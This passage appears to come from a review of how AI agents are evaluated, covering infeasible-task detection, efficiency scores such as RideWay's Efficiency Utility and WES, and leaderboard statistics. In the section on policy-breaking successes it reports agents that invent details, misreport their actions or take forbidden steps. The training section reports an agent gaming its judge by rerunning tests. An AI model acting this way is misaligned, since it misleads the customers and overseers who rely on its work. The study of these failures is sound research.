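Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without extended reasoning. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5. They took tasks that three models had solved and removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks, and human checkers confirmed 94.7% of a sample.

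The prompt told each model to first judge whether the task was feasible and to reply STOP if a required tool was missing. Averaged over four source benchmarks, GPT-5.5 still carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, and the small Qwen3.5-9B carried on with 73.9%. Runs that carried on used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

Cheng and colleagues had one model plan and another execute the plan, which reduced the rate of wrongly carrying on to as little as 2.6%. But they tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that always replied STOP would have scored 0%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the pairs were better at judging when to stop or just more likely to stop on any task.

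The combined score counts an agent as correct when it solves a feasible task or stops on an infeasible one. On the τ-bench portion, 107 of the 272 tasks are infeasible, so an agent that always stopped would score 39.3%, more than the 37.1% scored by the best of the nine models working alone.

### Leaving early when stuck

An agent may also have reason to stop on a solvable task if it is getting nowhere. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding et al., 2025) tests two ways to get agents to stop in such cases. One tells the agent in its prompt that it may exit. The other makes a separate call to the same model after every step to ask whether the run should end.

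An agent that can give up early can be scored on "redundancy steps", the steps a failed run takes after reaching its last new subgoal, and "progress degradation", the progress lost compared with a run that had no early exit. With a separate check on whether to stop, Mistral 24B's average run on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 25.9 steps to 20.5, and its success rate barely changed, from 58.2% to 57.5%. On BabyAI's grid-world tasks, the same method cut Llama 8B's average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6 but also cut its success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%.

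Progress degradation overstates the harm from early exit because it counts losses on individual tasks and ignores gains. When Llama 70B used both methods together on ALFWorld, its average progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet its progress degradation was 5.8 points. Ordinary variation between runs would make progress degradation positive even if early exit had no effect.

Stopping early is more useful if another agent can take over. When Mistral 24B stopped early and Llama 70B took over within the same 40-step limit, success improved by over 10% compared with Mistral alone. Llama 70B succeeded on 76.1% of the tasks working alone, so the handover makes most sense if the larger model is much more expensive to run.

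### Weighing a wrong surrender against a wasted run

Suppose success is worth $V$, finishing the run would cost $w$, and the agent has a probability $p$ of succeeding if it continues. Ignoring other consequences, it should continue when

$$pV > w$$

If a success saves $20 of a person's time and the rest of the run costs $1, the agent should give up only when its chance of success is below 5%. If success is worth $2, the threshold is 50%. Continuing costs more if a wrong action could damage a customer's account, and giving up costs more if a person has to investigate each time the agent does it.

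A benchmark cannot know these values for every user, so any single score for giving up will mislead some of them. Evaluators can instead report the agent's success rate on solvable tasks, the share of impossible tasks it recognises, and the share of solvable tasks it abandons, along with the average cost of each outcome. Running the same agent with and without the option to stop would also show how many of the abandoned tasks it could have solved.

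## Is a shorter successful run a better one?

An agent may take extra actions to check a booking before paying, explore an unfamiliar website or ask what the user wants. These actions can make success more likely, but efficiency scores such as SPL penalize every action beyond the reference solution.

In a game from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one of four cups hides a red cylinder, and the agent lifts cups one at a time before naming the right one. If it has lifted two cups without finding the cylinder, it can guess and be right half the time, or lift a third cup and know the answer. A correct guess makes the run one action shorter, so comparing successful runs by length favours guessing.

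Counting failures as zero mostly corrects this. If the reference solution takes three actions, the guesser averages 0.5 under SPL and the careful agent scores 0.75. But a check raises such a score only if it prevents enough failures to make up for the added length and the goal test would detect those failures.

### Asking people which extra steps they mind

*RideWay* (Han, Fang et al., 2026) bases its penalties for extra steps on human choices. The benchmark has 58 ride-hailing tasks in Chinese, such as booking an airport pickup or planning a trip with several stops. The agent talks to a simulated customer and has 26 tools, 18 for looking things up and 8 for making changes such as creating or cancelling a ride. Twenty-four models attempted each task three times, and a panel of three other models decided which runs succeeded. A person who independently judged 75 of the runs agreed with the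 panel on 90.7% of them.

Annotators did each task as the support agent, with the same simulated customer. Their median number of tool calls and median number of turns (messages to the customer) became the reference counts for that task. Across tasks, these averaged 7.5 calls and 9.1 turns. They describe competent human work and may not be the minimum.

The score, called Efficiency Utility, is

$$U = S \cdot 0.884^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \cdot 0.783^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}$$

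where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $e_{\text{tool}}$ and $e_{\text{turn}}$ are the calls and turns above the reference, or zero if the agent used no more than the reference. Six extra calls or three extra turns cut the score roughly in half.

In one successful airport pickup, Kimi K2.6 made 7 calls and sent 18 messages, while the reference run made 6 calls and sent 11 messages. With one extra call and seven extra messages, its score was $0.884 \times 0.783^7$, or 0.16. The agent asked for the same address three times, even though the customer had twice told it to handle the details.

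The penalties come from 320 votes on 44 of the tasks. For each vote, an annotator read two successful runs of the same task, without seeing the model names or the counts, and chose the more efficient one or declared a tie. Han and colleagues then fitted a cost $C$ to each run so that differences in cost would predict the choices:

$$C = 0.1235\,e_{\text{tool}} + 0.2448\,e_{\text{turn}}, \qquad P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_B - C_A)}}$$

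The score of a successful run is $e^{-C}$. An extra turn counts about twice as much as an extra call, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 3.0 times.

That ratio is better supported than the size of either penalty. If two runs differ by a single turn, the fitted model predicts that annotators will choose the shorter one 56% of the time. The 0.783 comes from those odds (44 to 56), but the score treats it as a 22% loss of value. If the annotators had chosen more consistently, the penalties would have been harsher, even if an extra turn bothered them no more than before. The annotators never compared an inefficient success with a failure, so their votes can't show that the airport pickup was worth only 0.16 of an efficient one, on a scale where leaving the customer without a ride is worth 0.

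The penalty for turns can also lower an agent's score for asking a useful question. Suppose an agent that otherwise matches the reference succeeds 80% of the time. If one more question would guarantee success, asking it would lower the agent's average score from 0.80 to 0.78. Han and colleagues recognise that an efficiency metric can discourage questions that would serve the user better, and recommend using theirs alongside measures of correctness, safety and satisfaction.

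### What the counts missed

To validate the score, Han and colleagues collected 80 more votes on the remaining 14 tasks. The annotator preferred one run to the other in 75 of these votes.

| Difference between the two runs | Pairs | Score agreed with annotator |
|---|---|---|
| More than three excess turns | 41 | 100% |
| One to three excess turns | 12 | 58.3% |
| Tool calls only | 22 | 50.0% |
| All pairs | 75 | 78.7% |

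Accuracy was 90.6% on pairs with different numbers of turns, but most of the correct results came from pairs with large gaps. On the other 34 pairs, the score was right 18 times, which is close to chance.

Much simpler rules did about as well. Adding up excess calls and turns with equal weight gave 77.3%, one fewer correct answer than the full score. Counting only turns was right on 49 of the 53 pairs where turns differed, compared with 48 for the full score. The penalty for tool calls therefore added nothing on this test. The penalty was more useful in a separate exercise where, for each of ten tasks, an annotator sorted eight successful runs into four levels of efficiency. The full score had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with the annotator, compared with 0.41 for tool calls alone. Turn counts could not rank the runs at all on two of the tasks.

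Annotators seem to have had real preferences even when only the tool calls differed, so indifference is an unlikely explanation for the 50% accuracy. A second annotator judged 23 such pairs and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them, while the score agreed with the two annotators on 52.2% and 60.9%. The annotators evidently saw something in the transcripts that the counts don't capture.

In 11 of the 22 pairs, the annotator preferred the run with more calls. Han and colleagues read all 11 and found that the extra calls were mainly checks. In one task, the customer wanted a male driver who didn't smoke and then changed the time of the ride. The agent dropped these driver requirements in the shorter run, which took 5 calls, but applied them again to both bookings in the longer run, which took 10. In another task, the agent had to plan a sightseeing circuit. The preferred run used 28 calls,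 compared with 20 in the other, and 18 of the 28 checked travel times between stops before the agent settled on an order.

The problem in the driver example comes partly from a fault in the success test. If the panel had failed the run that lost the customer's preference, that run would have scored zero and the longer one would have scored higher. A stricter success test might not help with the sightseeing trip, where both routes may have been acceptable and the annotator preferred the one the agent had checked.

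The sample has only 22 pairs, so an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. One annotator supplied most of the votes, and the annotators were interns and employees reading transcripts, not customers waiting for a car. Customers elsewhere may expect more or fewer questions, and Han and colleagues don't assume that the weights carry over to other languages or services. The weights are even less likely to suit a coding agent that works alone for an hour, where an extra test takes little of the user's attention.

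### Exploration on live websites

On an unfamiliar website, some of the extra steps are exploration. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They measured efficiency as

$$E = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{p_i}{\ell_i}$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks the agent completed, $p_i$ is its number of steps on task $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the number a human annotator took. Lower is better.

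Ranking the agents by $E$ would put OpenAI's Operator last, even though it had the highest success rate, at 61.3%. Its ratio was 2.6, and it took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. Xue and colleagues report ratios of about 1.0 for the other five agents, four of which succeeded on only about 30% of tasks. These agents tended to commit to one approach and get stuck when it failed. Operator explored more, rechecked the task's requirements, added filters it had missed, and fixed those it had set wrongly.

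Exploration may not explain the whole gap in success. The agents used different models, and Claude Computer Use 3.7, one of the other five, succeeded on 56.3% of tasks. Operator's ratio averages only its successful runs, so long searches on tasks that the other agents failed may have raised it.

A long run also doesn't show that an agent was being careful. Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and the open-source agent Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-up windows. The agent with the longest successful runs succeeded most often, but its own longest runs tended to be failures. Step counts alone can't show whether an agent is making progress or stuck in a loop.

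### Asking whether each call helped

An evaluator can instead judge the steps one by one. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the marginal tool utility of a call as the change it makes to the chance of solving the task:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{calls } 1,\dots,i) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{calls } 1,\dots,i-1)$$

A call is useful if $\Delta_i$ is positive. Tool efficiency is the share of a run's calls that are useful, so two runs with ten calls each can score 0.2 and 0.9. Estimating the probabilities directly would require restarting the agent many times from the points just before and after each call. Iskandar and Gamez instead had GPT-5.4 read the record up to each call and decide only whether $\Delta_i$ was positive.

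They tried this on 25 tasks in which an agent had to diagnose and fix a software fault. The agent could consult system logs, the developers' chat, and a tracker of tickets and specifications. They then removed tools to see whether the judge's verdicts matched the effect on success. The call counts cover only these three sources, and tool efficiency is averaged over runs.

| Model | Sources available | Tasks solved | Calls | Judged useful | Tool efficiency |
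|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Logs, chat, tickets | 8 | 204 | 82 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Logs | 9 | 87 | 58 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None | 6 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logs, chat, tickets | 9 | 104 | 32 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logs | 9 | 43 | 23 | 0.593 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 5 | – | – | – |

The judge had rated most log calls useful and most chat and ticket calls useless. Removing the chat and tickets more than halved the number of calls without reducing the number of tasks solved, while removing the logs as well led to three or four fewer successes. This supports the judge's ratings of each tool as a whole, although a difference of a few successes out of 25 is weak evidence.

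The judge's verdicts on individual calls are less certain. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge rated 30 chat and ticket calls useful, yet the model solved no fewer tasks without those sources. Iskandar and Gamez also rate a tool by subtracting its useless calls from its useful ones, which ignores how much each call helped. If only one of a tool's ten searches was useful, but it found a fault that nothing else could, the tool would score −8 and look removable.

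This measure can also undervalue checks. Suppose an agent rereads a booking before confirming it and finds a mistake one time in ten. In the other nine cases the booking would have been correct anyway, so restarting the agent from before and after the check would give the same result. Nine out of ten checks would therefore have a marginal utility of zero, even if the tenth prevented an expensive error. A judge reading the transcript might rate these checks higher, but the judge in this study often gave an empty search result as a reason for calling a query useless, even though an empty result can rule out a possible cause.

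*JET* (2026) finds unnecessary calls without rating each one. It studies agents that answer questions about a code repository, and has them answer after every step. The earliest step with the best-scoring answer is the "golden step", and every later call counts as over-exploration. This measures how long an agent continued after it could have answered, but locating the golden step requires the reference answer. The agent doesn't have that answer, so when it makes one more call to confirm its own, it doesn't know that it has already passed the golden step.

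### Rating the plan and its execution separately

A run can be wasteful because the agent planned badly or because it didn't follow its plan. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, use separate language-model judges for these faults. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action, and three of its scores concern efficiency:

- Plan quality is how well the stated plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable steps and chooses suitable tools.
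- Plan adherence is how closely the agent's actions follow that plan, whether or not the plan is good.
- Execution efficiency is how direct the actions were, whatever the plan said.

Suppose an agent in the green bed task writes out the four-action plan, then shuffles unrelated items 21 times before carrying it out. Its plan quality is high, but its adherence and efficiency are low. If it had instead written all 25 actions into its plan and followed them exactly, its adherence would be perfect but its plan quality would be low. Both runs have 21 excess actions, but a developer would fix the two agents differently.

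Jia and colleagues tested their judges on recorded runs of an agent answering GAIA questions. Experts had marked every error in these runs. On the 59 test runs, the full set of judges found 267 of the 281 errors (95%), while a single general-purpose judge found 55%. Results for individual judges were more mixed. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's reported errors that were real. Score agreement is how often the judge and a person gave a run the same rating on a three-point scale. Consistency (Krippendorff's alpha) is how well repeated runs of the judge agreed, with a maximum of 1.

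| Judge | Errors present | Errors found | Precision | Score agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 15 | 67% | 37% | 69.5% | 0.63 |
| Plan adherence | 64 | 89% | 51% | 86.4% | 0.83 |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93% | 76% | 35.6% | 0.93 |

The efficiency judge's ratings were the most consistent and the least accurate, so getting the same answer from a judge repeatedly is weak evidence that the answer is right. Random ratings would have matched the human ones about a third of the time. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores (0.62), so they give some indication of which runs were more efficient, but the levels were wrong. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge marked runs down for faults unrelated to efficiency. On 17 runs of a commercial data agent, its ratings matched human ones 88.2% of the time, so its accuracy may depend heavily on the type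 of task.

The plan-quality judge had few errors to find, and nearly two thirds of its reports were false alarms. It has no planner or human solution to compare with, so it has to estimate the best plan itself.

Comparing an agent's plans with human ones has a different weakness, because the human plans may leave out useful steps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), GPT-5 nano planned 104 web tasks in ordinary language. Its plans averaged 5.51 subgoals, compared with 3.04 in the human plans, and 29.4% of its steps matched no human step. The paper treats unmatched steps as redundant or irrelevant, but its examples include a backup search in case the first one fails and a check that the right page has loaded. The human planners may have done both without thinking to write them down.

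An agent can take few failed or redundant actions and still give a poor answer. *ClinAgent* (Vaccarella, Cantini et al., 2026) evaluates an agent that answers questions about clinical trials. Its plan-quality score is the share of actions that worked and did not fetch information the agent already had, with credit for failed actions that the agent then corrected. DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode had the best plan quality, at 0.97, but clinical experts gave its answers 0.45 out of 1. Without reasoning, its plan quality fell to 0.85 but its expert score rose to 0.65. The experts considered only four scenarios, so these scores are a reason to be cautious about the metric but are not enough to rank the models.

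### Successes that break the rules

An agent can also shorten a run by leaving out a step that the rules require, such as confirming that a customer is entitled to a refund. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right final state but violates a requirement along the way. They tested three models on τ-bench's airline and online-shop tasks, where the agent has to follow a written policy. A run passed their stricter test only if it succeeded and the agent also did all of the following:

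- took only actions that the policy allows
- described the policy correctly
- reported its own actions truthfully
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Domain | Success rate | Success with no violation | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
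| Kimi K2 Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Violations were therefore common even for the best model, but they varied in seriousness. Mistral's included invented flight details and wrong refund calculations. GPT-5 more often did something the policy forbids, or agreed to an action and never carried it out. Cao and colleagues weight all violations equally, so a misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. The percentages count successes with any violation, so the share that would have harmed a customer or the company is probably lower.

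GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models under test. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This review measures false alarms, but not how many violations the judge missed, including any of GPT-5's own. The benchmark also caused a few problems, such as when the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act.

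Action counts would not have revealed these faults. In the shop tasks, GPT-5 averaged 7.8 tool calls and Mistral 7.9, although Mistral's successes were almost three times as likely as GPT-5's to include a violation. Kimi would appear more efficient, with an average of 6.6, but it left out 0.67 required actions per run, compared with 0.23 for each of the others. Comparing runs with a reference solution that includes the required checks doesn't solve this if the score only penalises using more actions than the reference, because an agent that skips a check loses no points.

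### Training agents to take fewer steps

A weakness in an efficiency score matters more when developers use the score as a reward in training. Suppose a success earns 1 point and each tool call subtracts 0.05. A check that prevents a failure in fewer than one run in 20 then lowers the agent's expected reward, so training will tend to remove it, even if the rare failure is a payment to the wrong account. Removing such a check and removing a pointless call both raise the reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds that a strong penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

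Rewarding thoroughness has the opposite problem of encouraging unnecessary calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) notes that if an agent earns credit for every reference call it makes, with no penalty for extra ones, it can raise its score by calling more tools. The paper's solution is to penalize calls only beyond an allowance that grows with the task. With the setting it describes, an agent can make six calls without penalty on a task whose reference solution has four, which leaves some room for exploration.

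Some developers penalise runs for being too short. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which an agent loses 0.1 if it stops before making a minimum number of tool calls, while an agent that reaches the step limit gets zero with no further penalty. But a minimum encourages agents to pad their runs with unnecessary calls, and a reward for careful behaviour can do the same. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent rewarded for repeated attempts to fix and retest its code could mislead the model judging it by running the same test several times. The researchers therefore added simple programs that detect repeated or empty commands and subtract from the reward.

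A reward can also make checking depend on how sure the agent is. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an agent has completed a computer task, and the model can run an extra check before it answers. Skipping the check increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct unchecked verdict scores 1, a wrong unchecked one scores −1, and a check always leads to the correct verdict but reduces the score to 0.8. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right without the check, answering at once scores $2p - 1$ on average, so it should check whenever $p$ is below 90%. *RLVP* (2026) subtracts points for specific actions that a program can recognise as violations, rather than for length, so an agent can take extra steps as long as none of them breaks a rule.

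The clearest evidence that agents can be too brief comes from Sin and colleagues, who trained three small models on games like the one with the cups. Before training, the models often wrote that several answers were still possible and then chose one anyway. Rewarding only the final answer didn't fix this, since a lucky guess earns as much reward as an answer based on evidence. Across three benchmarks, two standard training methods that used this reward lowered average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 percentage points.

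Their own method uses the game's software to determine which answers the evidence still allows. It penalises an agent heavily for answering while several remain, even if the guess is right, and only slightly for taking an unnecessary step. Average accuracy rose by 17.1 points. On the training games, one model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 1.9 to 8.2 steps per episode and from 26.5% to 48.5% correct. The trained models improved because they gathered enough evidence more often; for a given amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before.

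The additional steps were not especially well chosen, though. On visual puzzles that the models had not trained on, training raised Qwen3.5-4B's move count from 12.4 to 29.3 and its accuracy from 20.2% to 32.1%. A program that tracked exactly which answers remained possible solved every puzzle in an average of 14.7 moves. The longer search was worthwhile, but the trained model used about twice as many moves as the program and still failed about two thirds of the puzzles.

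## Do fuller metrics change which agents look best?

Adding efficiency to a comparison often changes how agents rank, but mostly among agents with similar success rates. Many benchmarks have too few tasks to tell such agents apart, so a change in ranking may not be reliable.

### Success and efficiency in RideWay

On the ride-hailing benchmark RideWay, measuring efficiency as well as success seems to change which agents look best. Han and colleagues ranked 24 models by success rate and by Efficiency Utility, their score that gives credit only for successful runs and reduces it for extra tool calls and messages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.785, where 1 would mean the same order. Among the 12 models with the highest efficiency scores, the correlation was −0.161, with a 90% interval from −0.664 to 0.420, so the data don't show whether the relationship is positive or negative. MiMo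 v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 87.4%, but ranked tenth on efficiency.

However, the success rates cover all 58 tasks, while the efficiency scores cover only the 14 that Han and colleagues set aside for validation. MiMo succeeded on 90.2% of its attempts at the other 44 tasks but on 78.6% at those 14, where it tied for seventh on success. Its drop from first to tenth therefore owes more to the choice of tasks than to wasted steps. When both scores come from those 14 tasks, success and efficiency have a correlation of 0.873 across all models. For the top 12, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.41, which is still too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

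| Model | Success, 58 tasks | Success, 14 tasks | Efficiency score, 14 tasks | Average score per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 88.1% | 0.705 (1st) | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.1% | 92.9% | 0.661 (2nd) | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.9% | 73.8% | 0.628 (5th) | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6% | 88.1% | 0.606 (9th) | 0.69 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 78.6% | 0.590 (10th) | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.2% | 76.2% | 0.443 (14th) | 0.58 |
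| Granite 4.1 8B | 12.6% | 9.5% | 0.090 (21st) | 0.95 |

A success-gated score has to rise and fall with success, because failures add nothing to it:

$$\text{average score} = \text{success rate} \times \text{average score per success}$$

Across all 24 models, success rates on the 14 tasks range from 2.4% to 92.9%, so success largely determines the ranking. Among the top 12, success rates range only from 73.8% to 92.9%, and the average score per success ranges from 0.69 to 0.85. In both cases the highest value is about a quarter above the lowest, so efficiency affects the order about as much as success does. Gemma 4 31B rose from a tie for 13th on success to fifth on the efficiency score, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from a tie for second to ninth.

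Han and colleagues reject ranking models by the last column alone because it would repeat the selection problem found in Plancraft. Granite 4.1 8B would rank first, although it succeeded on only 4 of 42 attempts.

Repeatedly resampling the 14 tasks gives a 90% uncertainty interval for each efficiency score. The interval is 0.57 to 0.83 for GPT-5.5 and 0.44 to 0.73 for MiMo. Every model's interval overlaps with that of the next model down, and the highest-ranked model whose interval is entirely below GPT-5.5's is Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 14th place. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not that the ninth model is better than the tenth.

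Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, either. All the models attempted the same tasks, and a hard task tends to lower every model's score. An interval calculated from the difference between two models' scores on each task could therefore be narrower, and might reveal a gap that the separate intervals don't show.

### Changes of order in OSWorld-Human

Abhyankar and colleagues applied their Weighted Efficiency Score (WES), which penalises extra steps and long failures, to 16 desktop agents. Some agents move a long way in the ranking, although the top two keep their places and the researchers describe the relative order as "largely preserved". In the table, the first six agents worked from screenshots, and the last two also received a text description of the items on the screen.

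| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | WES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 40.3% | 14.4% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 100 | 26.5% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4V | 15 | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% |

UI-TARS-72B-DPO has the lowest success rate of the six screenshot agents but the third-highest WES. GPT-4o has a slightly higher WES than InfantAgent, which succeeded on more than three times as many tasks. This comparison is doubtful because the two agents had different step limits, and WES depends on the limit. However, GPT-4V had the same step limit and inputs as GPT-4o and succeeded slightly more often, and its WES is less than half of GPT-4o's.

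GPT-4o probably scores well in large part because its failed runs were short. Its WES is 78% of its success rate, so unless its successful runs tended to be shorter than the human solutions, its failed runs must have averaged no more than 3.3 of the 15 permitted steps. An agent that always gives up at once, which succeeds on 8.1% of OSWorld's tasks, would also do well. If the human solution to an infeasible task counts as one step, this agent's WES would be 7.6% with the same step limit, higher than that of three agents in the table.

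The paper's claim that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary comes from dividing the success rate of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 by its WES. The lower figure is 41.4/15.6. The higher one is 41.4/9.6, where 9.6% is its WES when the human solution counts all the actions a person could plan from one view of the screen as a single step. Both ratios include the penalty for long failures:

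$$\frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{WES}} = \frac{1}{\bar r\left(1-\bar p_{\text{fail}}/M\right)}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average ratio of human steps to agent steps in successful runs, $\bar p_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of a failed run, and $M$ is the step limit. If the agent's failed runs averaged 25 of the 50 permitted steps, $\bar r$ would be 0.75, which corresponds to about 1.3 times as many steps as the human solution. If they averaged 10 steps, $\bar r$ would correspond to about 2.1 times as many. The figure of 2.7 would be right only if the agent failed without taking any steps.

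These agents date from 2025 or earlier. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that frontier agents had exceeded 85% by July 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the same benchmark. The table shows how WES behaves but provides little information about current agents.

### The case for ranking by success

The case for using success rate as the main measure is strongest when agents fail often. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 failed on 59% of tasks. Halving the length of its successful runs would save time, but a person would still have to do more than half of the tasks.

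A success rate also doesn't depend on which reference solution an evaluator chooses. Grouping the human actions cut Agent S2's WES from 15.6% to 9.6%, even though the agent's runs were the same.

Costs can be harder to compare than success rates. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculates the cost of 333 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) using token logs and a single price list. The median published cost matched the recalculated estimate, but some were far off. One run on 50 software issues had a published cost of $489.29 and an estimated cost of $41.76, apparently because the leaderboard counted cached tokens twice. Another 16 runs used o3's old price, which made them look five times as expensive as they would at current rates. Anyone ranking agents by published cost could mistake these accounting differences for differences in efficiency.

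Efficiency scores may also depend more on individual tasks than success rate does. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared several measures on recorded runs from five families of benchmarks. Under a version of SPL, removing a single task could reverse the order of 5.5% of pairs of agents. This never happened under success rate, because removing one task can at most turn a lead into a tie. Ordinary SPL may be more stable than this version, which divides by the agent's path length without using a reference solution, so that a success in 2 steps counts 25 times as much as a success in 50.

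### When efficiency adds the most

Success rate separates agents best when they succeed on a moderate share of tasks. Diaz found that it detected few differences when nearly every agent succeeded or nearly every agent failed. Agents that all succeed can still differ in how many steps they take. When all agents fail, a score that gives credit only for success is also zero for all of them, so a measure of partial progress is more useful.

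Diaz tested the second case with simulated agents in three small grid worlds. The best agent was a program that solved every task by the shortest route, and 19 weaker versions replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. Success rate ranked only 12.8% of the pairs of agents correctly, compared with 91.8% for SPL. The test favours efficiency measures because the random actions often lengthened a run without making it fail.

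Across the recorded benchmarks, SPL had only a small advantage. It found statistically significant differences between 60.2% of pairs of agents, compared with 58.5% for success rate. A simpler rule found them in 77.8%. The rule compares two agents one task at a time:

- If only one agent succeeds, it wins.
- If both succeed, the faster one wins.
- If both fail, the one that made more progress wins, with speed as the tiebreaker.

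Under this rule, a fast failure never ranks above a slow success, and nobody has to decide how many steps a success is worth. On coding and research tasks where the records contained only success and step counts, it reduced the share of ties from 74.6% to 36.8%. However, it counts a one-step lead the same as a 50-step lead, and it ranks the faster run higher even if the slower agent used its extra steps to check its work.

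Comparing agents task by task also avoids the selection problem, which can favour the more successful agent too. In Diaz's example, agent A solves all five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and agent B solves four in an average of 7.75. Yet B is one step faster on each of the four tasks both solve. A's average is lower only because it includes a one-step task that B fails.

Close success rates may mean that agents are equally capable, or that the benchmark is too small to show a difference. On 48 software issues, Srinivasan and Menzies compared the most successful run, which cost $170.78, with one that cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer issues. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. If all $m$ of these tasks favour the same agent, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is

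$$p = 2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

This falls below the usual 5% threshold only when $m$ is at least 6, so on 48 tasks a gap of less than 12.5 percentage points cannot be significant. The gap here was 14.6 points, but it was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The more expensive run may still be better. If the gap is real, each extra success cost nearly $20, which could be a bargain for a company that would otherwise pay a programmer. Across seven benchmarks, Srinivasan and Menzies compared neighbouring runs on the Pareto frontier of cost and success. In 27 of 35 comparisons, they could not establish that the more expensive run succeeded more often.

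Testing agents on more tasks helps rank them, but doesn't always settle the order. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared the top ten entries on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, giving each code repository equal weight. Naming a winner required a lead of at least two percentage points, and 39 of the 45 pairs were too close or too uncertain to meet that rule.

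Benchmark designers can also separate strong agents by setting harder tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that frontier agents with success rates of 79% to 83% on the original benchmark reached at most 20.6% on its longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.5 reached 13.0%. Success rate can again distinguish these agents, but it doesn't count the large parts of failed tasks that they complete.

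### Results from 2026 leaderboards

Several benchmarks now report cost or steps alongside success rate, and the most successful agent sometimes does well on both. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer-service and business tasks. The top eight had success rates between 80.7% and 83.6%, and three of them had identical rates.

| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost |
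|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | $191.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 357 | $2.14 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash still ranks first when cost is included, but second-placed Claude Opus 5 is hard to justify because it solved five fewer tasks at almost 12 times the cost. GPT-4.1 Nano is much cheaper than either, but Gemini achieved 107 more successes than Nano at an extra cost of about 13 cents each. Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times, and Gemini came first every time, while closely ranked systems changed places.

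*MyPCBench* (2026) tested six models on 184 computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks perfectly, compared with 39.1% for the next model, and also earned the most credit per step, so measuring efficiency didn't change which model looked best. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Opus 4.6 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on most measures, and GPT-5.4 generally took fewer steps. Someone who cares about speed could reasonably prefer GPT-5.4.

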